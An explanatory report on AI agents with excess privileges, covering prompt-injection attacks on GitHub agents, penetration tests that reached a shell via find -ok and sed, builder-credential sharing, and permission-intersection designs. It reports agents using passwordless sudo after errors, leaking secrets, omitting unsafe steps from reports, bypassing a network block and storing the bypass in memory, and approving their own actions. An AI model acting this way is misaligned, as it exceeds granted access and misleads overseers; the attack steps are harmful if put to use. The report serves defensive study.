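Claude Code Action had a related fault in version 1.0.185. Before a run, the action checked that the person starting it had write access, and it was supposed to ignore comments added after that moment. Sood, in *Claude Code Action Bug*, explains that the two controls relied on different events. According to Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run*, a collaborator who could sort issues but not change code or start Claude could wait for a maintainer to start a run, then move the cut-off time forward and add their own text. The attacker had to be a known collaborator rather than a stranger, which narrows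 the risk, but the run they could influence had permission to change the repository.

A restriction therefore has to cover whose text the agent reads as well as who starts it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that ranks text by its author's standing in the project and by whether a maintainer has accepted it. An operator can limit the agent to text from owners, members and collaborators. That limit should keep a stranger's issue away from the model, but it also prevents the agent from triaging strangers' issues. The filter is not among the four settings that Levi lists for Noma's workflow.

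An agent that reads strangers' text needs so few permissions that a stranger who takes control of it can do little harm. If Cline's agent had been able only to read public files and label issues, a stranger could have made it mislabel issues but do little else. If the agent had kept its shell but the nightly job had not used the cache, a stranger could still have stolen the key for Claude and spent Cline's money, but could not have reached the publishing tokens by the route Khan found. Cline has since removed the cache from every job that handles publishing credentials and says any future triage agent will be read-only, with no shell. It has also stopped using long-lived npm tokens and now tests that old credentials no longer work instead of relying on a management page.

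IT Magazine's *GitLost* lists four recommendations from Noma. Ordinary software can enforce two of them, which are to give the agent only the permissions it needs and to limit what it may post in public. The other two are to never treat users' text as trusted commands and to separate that text from the commands before passing it to the model. These are harder to guarantee because they depend on the model.

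Most triage agents don't need access to private repositories. If a team wants its agent to compare a public bug report with private code, the agent can send its findings to a private channel, and a maintainer can write the public reply. This is slower, and the maintainer has to notice anything in the findings that should stay private.

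## Over-privileged agents on company platforms

Even if a company keeps outsiders from using its agents, the agents can still give employees access they should not have. An agent may run on a shared platform where its shell can reach other customers' files, or it may log in to company systems using the account of the colleague who built it.

### Two products that testers broke into

In 2025, a team at IBM Research ran penetration tests, which are authorised attacks meant to find weaknesses, on two unnamed proprietary agent products. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) report that they obtained a shell inside the hosting platform of each.

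One product was an assistant for GitHub repositories. When a maintainer put a special tag on an issue, the assistant copied the repository, looked for the cause of the bug and posted a suggested repair. Another tag made it write the new code, which a developer could then review. The testers attacked a separate copy of the system. They had the source code and a diagram of the infrastructure, which they say only saved time. A real attacker would have needed only permission to read a repository and open an issue, and a maintainer willing to tag that issue.

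The assistant could run shell commands from a permitted list, which its developers had compiled from the commands it used most in benchmark tests. They left out obviously dangerous commands such as rm, which deletes files. But two permitted commands can start other programs. The developers had banned the -exec option of the file-search command find, which runs a program on each result, but overlooked -ok, which does the same after asking for confirmation. An attacker's command can supply that confirmation itself. The other command, the text editor sed, has a little-known instruction that runs commands.

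An attack on other projects' code would go as follows:

1. The attacker opens an issue and hides instructions in a link with no visible text, which GitHub displays as blank space.
2. A maintainer sees an ordinary bug report and tags it.
3. The assistant reads the raw text, including the hidden part, and runs find or sed with the attacker's command.
4. That command connects the assistant's container (the isolated environment it runs in) to the attacker's server and gives the attacker a shell.
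5. From the shell, the attacker can open cloud storage that holds copies of other repositories registered with the assistant.

An attacker could also practice on their own repository, since anyone could install the assistant and it posted detailed replies even when an injection failed. After the test, the developers told Eykholt and colleagues that by tagging an issue, users consented to "any and all actions performed by the agent," but a maintainer can't meaningfully consent to text that GitHub doesn't show.

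The other product was a platform on which customers built chatbots and published them at a public web address. The testers started as ordinary customers. The platform offered a Python interpreter and a builder for custom tools, both of which ran any code the customer supplied. When the testers asked for code that would open a shell to an outside server, the model identified it as potentially unsafe and ran it anyway. A refusal would have made little difference, because the tool builder had a debugging page that ran code without involving the model.

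The developers had set few restrictions because they considered the platform a playground and expected customers to add safeguards before using an agent in production. But customers can secure only their own agents, not the container they run in. The testers found certificates and the addresses of internal services in that container. They also found that files remained after the session that created them, so one customer might read another's files. Eykholt and colleagues describe this as a risk and do not report reading another customer's data. The evidence is stronger for the GitHub assistant, because they confirmed that its container could reach the copies of the other repositories.

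Both systems let agents run arbitrary code with excessive privileges, unrestricted file access and outbound connections. The GitHub assistant's developers relied on the company's existing cloud monitoring, which did not flag the malicious commands because they came from a trusted internal service.

The team disclosed its findings and recommended sandboxes, limits on outgoing connections, finer access control and better logs, but does not report what the developers fixed. To judge whether agents had improved since 2025, it examined OpenClaw's code from February 2026 instead of retesting the two products. Customers of either product therefore can't tell from the paper whether the weaknesses remain.

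### Agents that log in as their builder

The testers had to get around at least some restrictions. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents with little or no programming, a builder can give colleagues too much access just by choosing a menu option.

Each tool that connects an agent to another service needs a login, and Microsoft offers two kinds. With end-user credentials, each colleague signs in with their own account, and the agent can do only what that account allows. With maker-provided credentials, the agent uses the builder's login no matter who is asking, which makes it a confused deputy for everything the builder's account can do through the tool. Microsoft's documentation warns that a colleague could then see information or perform actions reserved for that account.

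Builders have an understandable reason to want an agent to use their login when other people run it. In January, Duffy (2026) asked on Microsoft's support forum how to get this option back after it seemed to disappear. His agent looked things up in ServiceNow, a system for managing IT requests, and had begun asking his teammates for ServiceNow logins they didn't have. He considered his own read-only access sufficient. Read-only access does rule out tampering, but someone at his company presumably decides who gets a ServiceNow account. With his login in the agent, his teammates could read ServiceNow data without that person knowing.

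Microsoft's statements about default credentials are confusing because they describe different settings. Its page on credentials says that both end-user and builder credentials are enabled by default, meaning that a builder may choose either. Its page on security scans says that connectors and automated workflows start with end-user credentials, and that builders who switch to their own see a warning before publishing. A February post on ten common misconfigurations (Microsoft, 2026) contradicts itself. It describes end-user credentials as the default for tools, but also says that builders use their own login because this is "the default setting of certain tools".

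BeyondTrust's *Inside Copilot Studio* reports that the product often preselects the builder's credentials. BeyondTrust sells software for controlling privileged access, so it benefits from concern about this risk, but its claim matches one of Microsoft's statements. The accounts may describe different tools or versions. Either way, builders should check the setting on each tool.

Administrators can forbid maker-provided credentials. Microsoft first announced this control for September 2025, according to HandsOnTek's *Microsoft Copilot Studio*. A later notice, reposted by Itelio, scheduled general availability for 25 August 2026. Both notices describe the block as off by default. When an administrator turns it on, every agent in the affected part of the company changes immediately, and colleagues have to sign in to each service themselves. Agents that run on a schedule or in the background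 stop working because nobody is there to sign in, so a company that depends on them has a reason to leave the block off.

Two newer features may make that choice easier. According to Microsoft's documentation, event triggers, which start an agent when something happens, can use only the builder's credentials. A preview that Itelio lists for 30 July was to let triggers use end-user credentials instead. Another preview, which Itelio lists for 24 July, was to stop builders from sharing agents that rely on unsafe identities, including the builder's own login. That would target the harmful combination of sharing an agent and running it on the builder's login, since a builder who is the agent's only user gains no extra access from it.

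Microsoft considers the builder's login acceptable for low-risk uses, such as finding a support team's phone number or a weather forecast. If only certain people may see the data, each user should sign in. By that rule, Duffy's agent is acceptable only if everyone who can open it is allowed to read everything he can see in ServiceNow.

### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also misuse excess access when nobody wants it to. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple tasks, such as summarising a file, and simulated seven errors, including a missing file, a web page that no longer existed and a file the agent had no permission to read. The tests involved no attacker and no hidden instructions. The researchers call unsafe behaviour in response to such an error an accidental meltdown, and they distinguish 13 kinds, from searching through unrelated files to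 inventing results.

Most runs used GPT-5 in four agent programs: Codex, Magentic-One, HAL Generalist Agent and Claw Code. Smaller sets used other OpenAI models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20, and a pilot tested Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (64.9%) contained at least one behaviour of medium or high severity, as did 53 of 80 runs in the Opus pilot. The agents left about half of these behaviours out of their final reports to the user. The errors triggered the behaviours, since 406 successful runs without an error contained only one of medium severity and none of high severity.

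The 64.9% does not measure how often company agents cause damage, because every run in that total had an error built in and the count includes plans, failed attempts and advice to the user, such as a suggestion to loosen a file's permissions. The figure also depends on the mix of tasks, since the missing web page accounts for 120 of the 228 error runs for each GPT-5 agent. A language model graded the runs. It agreed with human experts on 96.5% of a sample of behaviours, but a second model agreed with it on whether a meltdown had occurred in only 82% of 150 runs.

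Two of the tasks directly involve broad privileges. In one, the agent could not read the file it had to summarise, but sudo worked without a password. In the other, it needed higher privileges to look up a value in a protected file. The researchers recorded 22 cases of privilege escalation (trying or planning to use higher rights) in 72 GPT-5 runs of the summary task, and 44 in 72 runs of the lookup task.

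One agent that lacked permission to open a file searched the machine and learned from the log of sudo commands that it could use sudo itself. It then printed all the environment's settings, which included the value it was looking for and the researchers' OpenAI key. It reported the value without opening the file.

Without passwordless sudo, that agent could not have used administrator rights, although it might have tried something else. Jha and colleagues did not repeat the tasks with narrower permissions, so their experiment didn't measure how much least privilege would help overall. Least privilege would not have helped in one trial run, because the agent needed only web access. After failing to find a file on a researcher's website, that agent, running GPT-5.2, read every text file in the researcher's GitHub repositories. One file contained a safety test that included requests for instructions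 on making a bioweapon. OpenAI blocked the account, and the university's administration and campus security eventually became involved.

An agent's actions may later affect people other than its user. In the Claude Code pilot, an agent was running in a mode that directed it to keep going. It bypassed a network block and saved working instructions for doing so in its persistent memory, where later agents could read them. Its final answer mentioned the bypass but not the saved instructions.

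Jha and colleagues considered stopping agents after a set number of steps, because runs with meltdowns tended to be longer. Their preliminary analysis found that a step limit also prevented much useful work. Longer reasoning did not reduce meltdowns, and among OpenAI's models, five of the 13 kinds of meltdown were more common in more capable models. A company can expect its agents to encounter missing files far more often than attacks, so these failures deserve as much attention as prompt injection.

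### What vendors' surveys can show

Surveys suggest that excess access is common, but the companies behind them often sell a remedy. 1Password sells password and credential management and is developing a product that ties each credential to an agent and to the person who authorised it. It surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, agents at about four in ten organisations reached data they were not approved to access. A third of the developers who use agents reported a breach or security incident linked to over-privileged non-human accounts, which can include ordinary service accounts as well as agents.

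Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents. Of these, 65% said an agent had acted outside its intended scope. TechInformed splits the 65% into 29% who reported a measurable effect on the organisation and 36% who caught the problem before it had one. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* gives the 29% as a share of the affected companies only, but 29% and 36% add up to 65% only if both are shares of all respondents.

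The same survey found that 32.7% of organisations give agents least-privilege access. Cequence Security said in its press release that the remaining two-thirds run on broad standing permissions. This may overstate the finding, since access can exceed the minimum without being broad. When asked how they check authorisation, only 21.3% said they relied on standing permissions.

Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* covers a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Three in four organisations had seen at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year, and about a quarter reported that an AI system had accessed data it should not have. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, who comments on the results in the article, recommends enforcing a boundary around one sensitive agent first. The advice is sensible, but Illumio has a commercial interest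 in it because it sells software for containing breaches.

None of these figures is a failure rate for agents. If companies each ran 50 agents, and each agent had an independent 2% chance of acting out of scope in a year, about 64% of the companies would have at least one incident to report, even though 98% of the agents behaved properly. Respondents also decide for themselves what an agent's intended scope was, and they can't report incidents they didn't notice. Sponsors can also influence the questions. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, discloses that Token Security, an agent security vendor, paid for the group's January 2026 survey and helped write the questionnaire.

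In the Cequence survey, 94% of respondents were at least moderately confident that their agents did not have excess access, but only a third gave agents least privilege, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*. Security leaders have little reason to understate their own precautions, so the surveys are reasonable evidence that most large companies haven't applied least privilege to their agents, but weak evidence of how much harm results.

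### Approval, expiry, logging and a named person

Companies already have rules that require human access to have approval, an end date, a log of its use, and a named person responsible for it. The table shows which of these rules was missing or failed in each case.

| Finding | Rule | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The GitHub assistant ran hidden commands | Approval | The developers treated a tag on an issue as approval of every command |
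| Monitoring missed the malicious commands | Logging | The alarms trusted internal traffic, and the logs did not always include the agent's own steps |
| Files remained on the chatbot platform | Expiry | The platform did not reliably delete one session's files before the next |
| Colleagues use the builder's login | Approval | The builder shares access without asking whoever granted it |
| Agents use sudo after an error | Approval | Nobody has to confirm the use of administrator rights |
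| Agents keep running after their owner leaves | Named person | No one takes over responsibility |

Before a company can approve an agent's access, it has to write down what the agent is for. In the survey of 1,100 respondents, defining an agent's permitted actions ranked last among the controls listed, and only a quarter named it as one of their two main controls. Nandakumara suggests listing the three or four things an agent needs to do and limiting it to those. He thinks companies put this off because they don't want to disrupt a useful agent and plan to restrict it once they understand it better.

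In the 1Password survey, 40% of developers gave agents access that continued after the task ended. An expiry date would cut off such access, but can cause outages if nobody tracks it. One network administrator described a major outage caused by an agent's expired credential. The cause took a long time to trace because the company kept almost no records for non-human accounts. Whoever approves a credential should therefore get a reminder before it expires.

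Logs have to come from the systems the agent uses, because an agent's final report is unreliable if it omits half of the agent's unsafe behaviour. In the Cequence survey, 46% of respondents could not easily and completely list what a particular agent had done in the previous 30 days. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports that seven of the 202 organisations most often first learned of out-of-scope behaviour from a customer or partner. When an agent uses maker-provided credentials, a connected service's logs identify the builder, so an investigator would also need the agent's own records to find the requester.

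Many agents have no clear owner. The Cloud Security Alliance reports in another publication that only 15% of organisations have a defined owner for more than three-quarters of their agents. Microsoft warns in its February post that agents can keep running, and keep their access to data, after their owner has left. It recommends searching the platform's inventory for these agents and quarantining any that nobody will take ownership of.

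The vendors disagree about who should be responsible. Jason Meller of 1Password says it is whoever authorised the agent's access, regardless of who writes the prompts. Nandakumara holds the business leader who approved the agent's use responsible for the outcome, and leaves the limits on its access to the head of security. Meller's rule works well when an administrator grants the access, but badly for an agent like the one Duffy wanted, where the builder authorises the use of his own login and may have no right to share it. A company that allows maker-provided credentials should therefore require the person in charge of the connected system to give a second approval before the builder shares the agent.

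## Designs that limit what an agent can do for each person

Approval and expiry rules govern what access an agent receives, but everyone who can message the agent may still be able to use all of that access. Developers have four main ways to change this: give each group of people its own agent, confine the agent in a sandbox, issue credentials that work for only one task, or check the requester's own rights before each action. Only the last directly prevents requesters from using permissions that the agent has and they lack.

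### A separate agent for each group

OpenClaw's maintainers recommend separate gateways for people who might act against each other, and the same idea works for other agents. An administrator sorts people into groups whose members may all use the same data. Each group gets an agent with its own memory, its own accounts on the connected systems and, preferably, its own machine. If the sales team's agent has no login for payroll, nobody in sales can get payroll data out of it, however they phrase the request.

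Claude Tag puts Anthropic's model Claude in a company's Slack channels. According to Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026), Claude has a separate identity in each private channel and one shared identity across public channels. It logs in to other services with its own accounts, and what it learns in a private channel stays there. Anthropic decided against having Claude use the requester's login in channels because several people may steer the same task, and Claude may still be working after they have all logged off.

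Anthropic says a shared channel can never give members access to someone's private documents, because it involves no personal logins. But it can give them access to company resources they can't open themselves. For example, a member who can't open a code repository can ask Claude to read it if the channel's profile includes that repository. Anthropic calls this unusual but necessary. Administrators can avoid it by giving the channel access only to what its least-privileged member may use.

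Separate agents must also be unable to fetch restricted information for each other. *GreyZone* (2026) tested this on Clawith, a platform for company agents, where a private agent held a confidential memo about a merger negotiation. Alice, an ordinary member, could not contact that agent, but her group's assistant could. The assistant refused her at first. She later claimed that the project lead had cleared her on Slack, and the assistant passed on her request without mentioning that her access was still in question. She obtained all three protected details, including the bid ceiling. A single episode cannot establish a failure rate, but it shows that a link between two agents can undo their separation.

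### A sandbox with limited network access

An administrator can sandbox an agent by running its tools in an isolated environment that contains only the folders the work requires, with passwords and configuration kept outside. A filter allows outgoing traffic only to listed destinations. An injected command can still damage files in the sandbox, but it can't access the rest of the machine or send data to an unlisted server.

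Pirch and colleagues propose treating the model the way an operating system treats an untrusted user. The runtime would act like the kernel and check every privileged operation, even if someone had manipulated the model into requesting it. Extensions would declare the permissions they need, so a weather extension could not read email. Each tool call would receive only the data it needs, and each user would get a separate session store and working folder. The same network rules would cover the browser, the shell, email and chat, because an attacker blocked from one will try another.

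The attacks on four agents show how much protection existing sandboxes provide. OpenClaw ran without a sandbox, which is its default. IronClaw is a security-focused reimplementation of OpenClaw. Nanobot is a minimal agent, tested with its optional sandbox on, and NemoClaw wraps OpenClaw in a container.

| Attacks that succeeded | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the agent's code, settings and secrets | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
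| By one user on another's data or account details | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Through outgoing messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The sandboxes stopped most attacks on the agent itself but did little to protect users from each other, because everyone who shares the agent works inside the same sandbox. The tests covered only attacks and did not measure how much useful work the restrictions prevented.

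A network filter also can't control what an agent sends to a permitted destination. It would not have stopped the leak in Noma's demonstration, where the agent posted private files in a GitHub comment that it was allowed to write.

### Credentials that work for one task

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) proposes an operating system that gives an agent new permissions for each task. Before starting, the agent submits a manifest, a structured list of the files, websites, tools and outputs the task requires and the points where a person must confirm. Software outside the agent checks the manifest and creates an interface that offers only what it lists. If the manifest doesn't include network access, the agent has no command for using the network.

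The agent then receives tokens tied to its identity, the manifest, the chain of requests and a budget. The real passwords stay in a separate gateway, which contacts outside services for the agent. A hijacked agent therefore has no password to copy, and its token should fail in any other task. Zhao and colleagues describe an architecture but leave open how to build the environment the agent runs in.

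Tying the token to the request matters because a short lifetime alone doesn't prevent misuse. Someone who steals a ten-minute bearer token can use it until it expires, and *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) explains that nothing requires that use to follow from the request for which the token was issued.

Even a well-made task credential doesn't establish that the requester was entitled to the task. If a contractor asks for a summary of the payroll folder, a token that opens only that folder fits the task, even if the contractor isn't allowed to see payroll data. Zhao and colleagues assume that manifests and approvals come from a trusted source. On a shared agent, somebody has to make sure that a contractor's message can't become the manifest.

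### Checking the requester's own rights

The remaining design asks whether the requester could have performed the action without the agent. For agent A and requester u, the permitted set is

allowed(u) = P(A) ∩ P(u)

The symbol ∩ means the intersection, the permissions that appear in both sets. It leaves what remains of the agent's permissions after the excess is gone. The contractor who may use two of a small company's 12 resources can reach those two through the agent and no others. A request would go through these steps:

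1. The gateway identifies the sender by permanent account ID and attaches that identity to the request.
2. The model proposes a tool call, such as opening a particular file.
3. Software outside the model looks up whether the agent may make that call and whether the requester may.
4. The call runs only if both may, regardless of any argument in the conversation.

Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) gives an example with five documents. Bob, who belongs to Finance and Admin, can open three of them, including one that is public. When he uses an agent with access to Finance and Engineering, he can open only two. The agent can't show him the Admin document because the agent lacks access to it, and it can't show him the Engineering document because Bob lacks access to that one. A token records each handover from person to agent and from agent to agent, and each handover can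 only narrow access. If Alice, who belongs to Finance and Engineering, uses the same agent and it hands her request to a second agent limited to Engineering and Admin, she can open only Engineering and public documents.

Limits on the task are still needed alongside the intersection. In the invoice example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a user asked for a summary and a hidden instruction caused a payment. If that user may make payments, the intersection allows this one. The system would also need the set T of permissions that the task requires, and would allow only P(A) ∩ P(u) ∩ T. The read-only restriction belongs in T, and every agent in the chain would have to preserve it.

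Some vendors already offer parts of this. Microsoft documents a toolkit that computes a permission intersection separately for each company a task concerns. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* describes an option that limits an agent to a subset of the roles of whoever invoked it. Anthropic plans to add a check so that Claude acts only when both the channel's profile and the requester's permissions allow it, which is the intersection in the formula.

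These designs are harder to apply to work that runs without a requester. Red Hat's system rejects any request that isn't tied to a user, so a nightly report would have to run under someone's name. The job would then keep using that person's permissions long after they had forgotten about it.

### When the whole channel reads the answer

Everyone in a group channel can read the agent's reply to one person's request. Suppose an agent can read ten files, Anna is allowed to read eight of them, and Ben is allowed to read only two of Anna's eight. In a channel she shares with Ben, Anna asks the agent to summarise everything it has on a customer. If the agent checks only Anna's permissions, it can use all eight files, and its summary may reveal to Ben what is in the six he can't open.

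A reply that suits the channel can draw only on files that everyone present may read. If the channel C contains the people v₁ to vₙ, the readable set is

readable(C) = P(A) ∩ P(v₁) ∩ … ∩ P(vₙ)

With Anna and Ben in the channel, the readable set has two files. If a guest who isn't allowed to read either file joins, the set is empty. Actions need a different test. When Anna asks the agent to accept a code change, the agent uses only her authority, so it shouldn't refuse just because Ben isn't allowed to accept the change. But its confirmation shouldn't reveal anything Ben isn't allowed to see.

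*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent can read everyone's salary and answers questions in a chat channel. OAuth, the usual standard for letting an application act on someone's behalf, was built for one person at a time. According to the paper, there is no standard method for limiting an agent to the permissions that all members of a channel share.

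Kolhe (2026), in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, proposes computing the overlap in permissions before the agent retrieves anything. A salary file outside that overlap then never reaches the model. A filter on the finished reply would have to recognise every sensitive figure, including those the model had reworded. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software, but the argument for computing the overlap first holds regardless. He concedes that the overlap will be wrong if the company's permission records are wrong.

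An agent's use of stored memories also needs to be limited. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) describes a design that labels each memory with the people who were present when the agent recorded it. The agent may use the memory later only if everyone now present was also there then. It can therefore bring up something from the group chat in a member's private chat, but not the reverse. If the software can't tell who is present, it supplies only public information.

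In 79 synthetic scenarios, the text prepared for the model included the permitted facts and no forbidden ones. Liu acknowledges that the absence of forbidden facts follows from the rule itself and does not measure resistance to real attacks. The rule also blocks harmless uses. If Anna and Ben each tell the agent privately when a meeting starts, the agent can't mention the time in their shared channel.

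*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) extends the rule to saving. The software refuses to store a memory if it can't determine who was present, and it lets people grant access to one exact audience. Separate grants don't combine, so a memory opened to Anna by one grant and to Ben by another still stays out of a channel that contains both. Neither paper's rule accounts for people who join later, however, so on a chat service that shows newcomers old messages, someone who joins next week can read this week's answer.

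### Rules the agent cannot change

A company can't write a separate rule for every combination of person and file, so attribute-based access control uses characteristics of both, with rules such as "members of the finance team may read documents labelled finance". An employee who changes teams loses the old access without anybody editing a list. Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets the policy and users and programs can't loosen it, whereas in ordinary file sharing a file's owner can open it to others. The agent therefore can't make an exception to a mandatory policy, even if someone persuades it to try.

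*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in a system called SEAgent. An administrator labels each agent, tool and database. SEAgent tracks how information moves between them and can allow an action, block it or ask the user. In one attack scenario, a smart home lets guests leave messages but lets only the owner open the front door. A guest leaves a message telling the agent to open the door, and the owner asks the agent to read the messages aloud. A rule on the path from guest messages to the door could block the command even if the model obeyed the guest.

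SEAgent stopped every attack in the benchmarks Ji and colleagues used and completed about as many ordinary tasks as an unprotected agent. IsolateGPT, an older design that gives each tool its own isolated model, completed up to 34% fewer, and it raised false alarms in up to 20% of tasks with several tools. Strong restrictions therefore need not make an agent much less useful, but a clumsy design can. Ji and colleagues assume that an agent exceeds its task only when an attacker prompts it to. This assumption leaves out the agents in Jha and colleagues' experiments, which sought administrator rights after an ordinary error.

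Most research on agent permissions is about protecting users, but the owner of a shared agent may also need protection from them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 systems that let users decide what their agents may do. It assessed whether the systems required little effort from the user, defined policies formally, and enforced them deterministically, with the same result every time. About half of the systems addressed each of these goals, but none fully achieved all three. Only one, GuardAgent, accounted for malicious users in settings with several people or agents. The others mainly protect a user from a misled agent or an untrustworthy tool.

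Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June. Most either asked for approval often or left the decision to a model that users could barely control. Claude sometimes approved its own actions when its permission setting was "Needs approval", and in one test it created an email draft without asking. Such behaviour may change with any update, but an owner can't rely on an approval step without checking that it stops the action.

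### What NIST and OWASP ask about identity

More than 20 experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked permission frameworks for agents as the third most important task in AI security. One author discloses that he co-founded a company whose product would benefit.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on standards for AI agents. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* aims for agents that act securely on behalf of users and work with one another, through industry-led standards and open protocols. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* places the initiative under NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

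Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) raise detailed questions about identity in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from another NIST centre that was open for comment until 2 April. They ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last for one task, and how to connect it to the human who authorised the work. They also ask how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, and how to decide whether users may see an answer that combines several sources. That last decision is part of the difficulty in Anna and Ben's channel.

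The standards under consideration include OAuth, SPIFFE (which gives programs cryptographic identities) and Next Generation Access Control (which bases decisions on attributes). The project would begin with agents inside companies and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. Booth and colleagues intend to produce a practice guide with worked examples, but the draft consists mostly of questions.

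The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released on 9 December 2025 by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, draws on failures that have already happened. It includes an entry called Identity and Privilege Abuse, which OWASP (2025) links to leaked credentials that let agents act far beyond their intended scope. *OWASP ASI03*, a summary of the entry by the security vendor PointGuard AI, lists a powerful agent that gives its full access to an agent with a narrow role, credentials that a later session misuses, and a weak agent that relays instructions to a stronger one. Alice used the last route to reach the merger memo.

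OWASP's list is more useful than the NIST draft for a team that already runs a shared agent and needs to know what to look for. The NIST draft is better for designing the controls, because it covers questions about delegation and audiences that come up before those choices are fixed in a product.

### Fatigue, effort and broad tasks

Critics of tighter permissions often point to approval fatigue, the tendency to grant too much after too many requests. Michael and Roesner warn about it, as do Pirch and colleagues. The best remedy is to ask people less often. For most calls, the system can check the requester's rights against the company's permission records without asking anyone. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues go further and train a model on the factors that influence users' permission decisions. That may work for decisions about a person's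 own data, but it can't determine what Ben may read, because Anna's habits are no evidence of his rights. Requests that still need human approval have to reach someone with the authority to give it. Natalie, whom Ash asked to confirm the reset of Chris's mail program, did not have that authority.

Policies are also hard to write. *AC4A* (2026) turns a user's typed sentence, such as one granting access to the calendar for July, into a structured permission. When it blocks something, it shows which permission is missing. This saves effort, but a model does the translation, so somebody should check the result. Michael and Roesner add that AC4A relies on outside tools to enforce the permissions, and those tools may themselves use AI. For a shared agent, reusing existing file permissions is usually easier than writing new ones, provided the existing ones are accurate.

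Limiting an agent's access is harder to defend when its tasks are broad. Anthropic reports that Claude became more valuable inside the company with each system it could access, because it could combine a chat thread, a document and a database query in one answer. Anthropic says that the most successful teams grant generous access from the start and cut it back later, but it also advises administrators to start with a basic profile in a few channels and extend it one grant at a time. The second approach is safer for a shared agent because it doesn't rely on incidents to reveal excessive permissions.

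An agent can also have broad access overall but use only a small part of it for each request. If an engineer needs logs she can't normally open, the person in charge of those logs can approve a single use. Anthropic plans temporary grants of this kind. The engineer has to wait for the approval, which is a drawback during an outage.

Sometimes, though, people should get a result from data they may not see. A manager might need the total salary budget without the individual salaries, and a strict intersection of permissions would block this because she can't open the salary file. It would also have stopped Hardy's compiler from recording its usage statistics. In both cases the developer can build a tool that does only the permitted task, such as returning a department's total, and give people permission to use it. The developer of the salary tool then has to set a minimum department size, because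 the total for a very small department could reveal somebody's pay.

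## Whether a test outside the recommended set-up is fair

Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, considers the February study misleading. He argues that he and the other maintainers had already recommended the kind of limits that would have protected Ash and Jarvis, and that the researchers ignored this advice. He is right that the researchers at first left out something important. But the strongest form of his argument, that the results therefore don't apply to the product, is wrong for several of the findings.

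### What the researchers disclosed, and when

In the first version of the paper, Shapira and colleagues listed the unrestricted shell, some agents' sudo rights and the absence of tool restrictions among their "project-specific choices", which went beyond OpenClaw's default mechanisms. A careful reader could therefore tell that the owners had added access. But the set-up section did not mention that the maintainers advised against any of these choices, and neither did the sections on the test procedure and on which failures better engineering could fix.

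A copy of the web version from 10 April introduces the same list with the words "In contrast to the default settings". In a new paragraph, Shapira and colleagues say they did not implement OpenClaw's security recommendations, which include not giving untrusted people direct access to channels like Discord. They call the result a "homebrewed" system for several agents and users. Penligent, a security vendor, described this disclosure in an article that was online by 12 March, so the researchers made it within 17 days of releasing the paper. They did not change the abstract, where they claim to have found vulnerabilities in "realistic deployment settings".

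Sudo was a real addition to OpenClaw's defaults, but the new wording overstates the set-up's departure from them in two places. OpenClaw probably already allowed shell commands without approval by default when the study began. Both versions of the paper also describe an agent's ability to edit its own instructions as a standard part of OpenClaw, yet the web version lists it as a departure from the defaults.

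Shapira and colleagues also write that the recommendations "emphasize" that OpenClaw agents are not meant for several users. The maintainers added a plain warning about this only after the two weeks of testing, so the researchers had no such warning to follow. They did disregard the January advice to be deliberate about who could talk to an agent and what it could touch.

### Steinberger's criticism

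Steinberger replied in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post on OpenClaw's blog. He calls the paper "the loudest example of the incentive problem", meaning that the security industry rewards people for disclosing flaws but not for repairing them. He had some reason to be tired of alarming reports. Between 10 January and 30 April, the project received 1,309 reports, and the maintainers closed 746 of them as invalid, including 95 of the 109 labelled critical.

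He objects that the researchers ran OpenClaw "in sudo mode with disabled guardrails, broad shell access and no sandboxing" and presented the results as what users get by default. He acknowledges that they have since added a short disclosure, but points out that the headlines stayed the same.

He had raised the subject in April, at a conference that AI Engineer (2026) held in London. According to the organisers' summary of his talk, *State of the Claw* (Steinberger, 2026), he objected to demonstrations that ignore the recommendations or deliberately widen an agent's privileges, and he asked evaluators to disclose their configuration. He also named the paper and accused it of leaving out the privileged mode to be sensational, according to Video Highlight's automated notes on the recording, *State of the Claw*. If he did say that, he was mistaken, because the paper's first version mentions sudo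 and the fuller disclosure had been public for about a month.

Steinberger is right about the headlines. Tangermann covered the study for Futurism, a technology news site, under the title *OpenClaw Bots Are a Security Disaster*. Few people would have guessed from that title that the owners had let strangers give the agents orders. Shapira and colleagues did not write the headline, and they state in both versions of the paper that they do not mean "to critique an unfinished product". But the abstract's reference to realistic deployments made such a headline easier to write.

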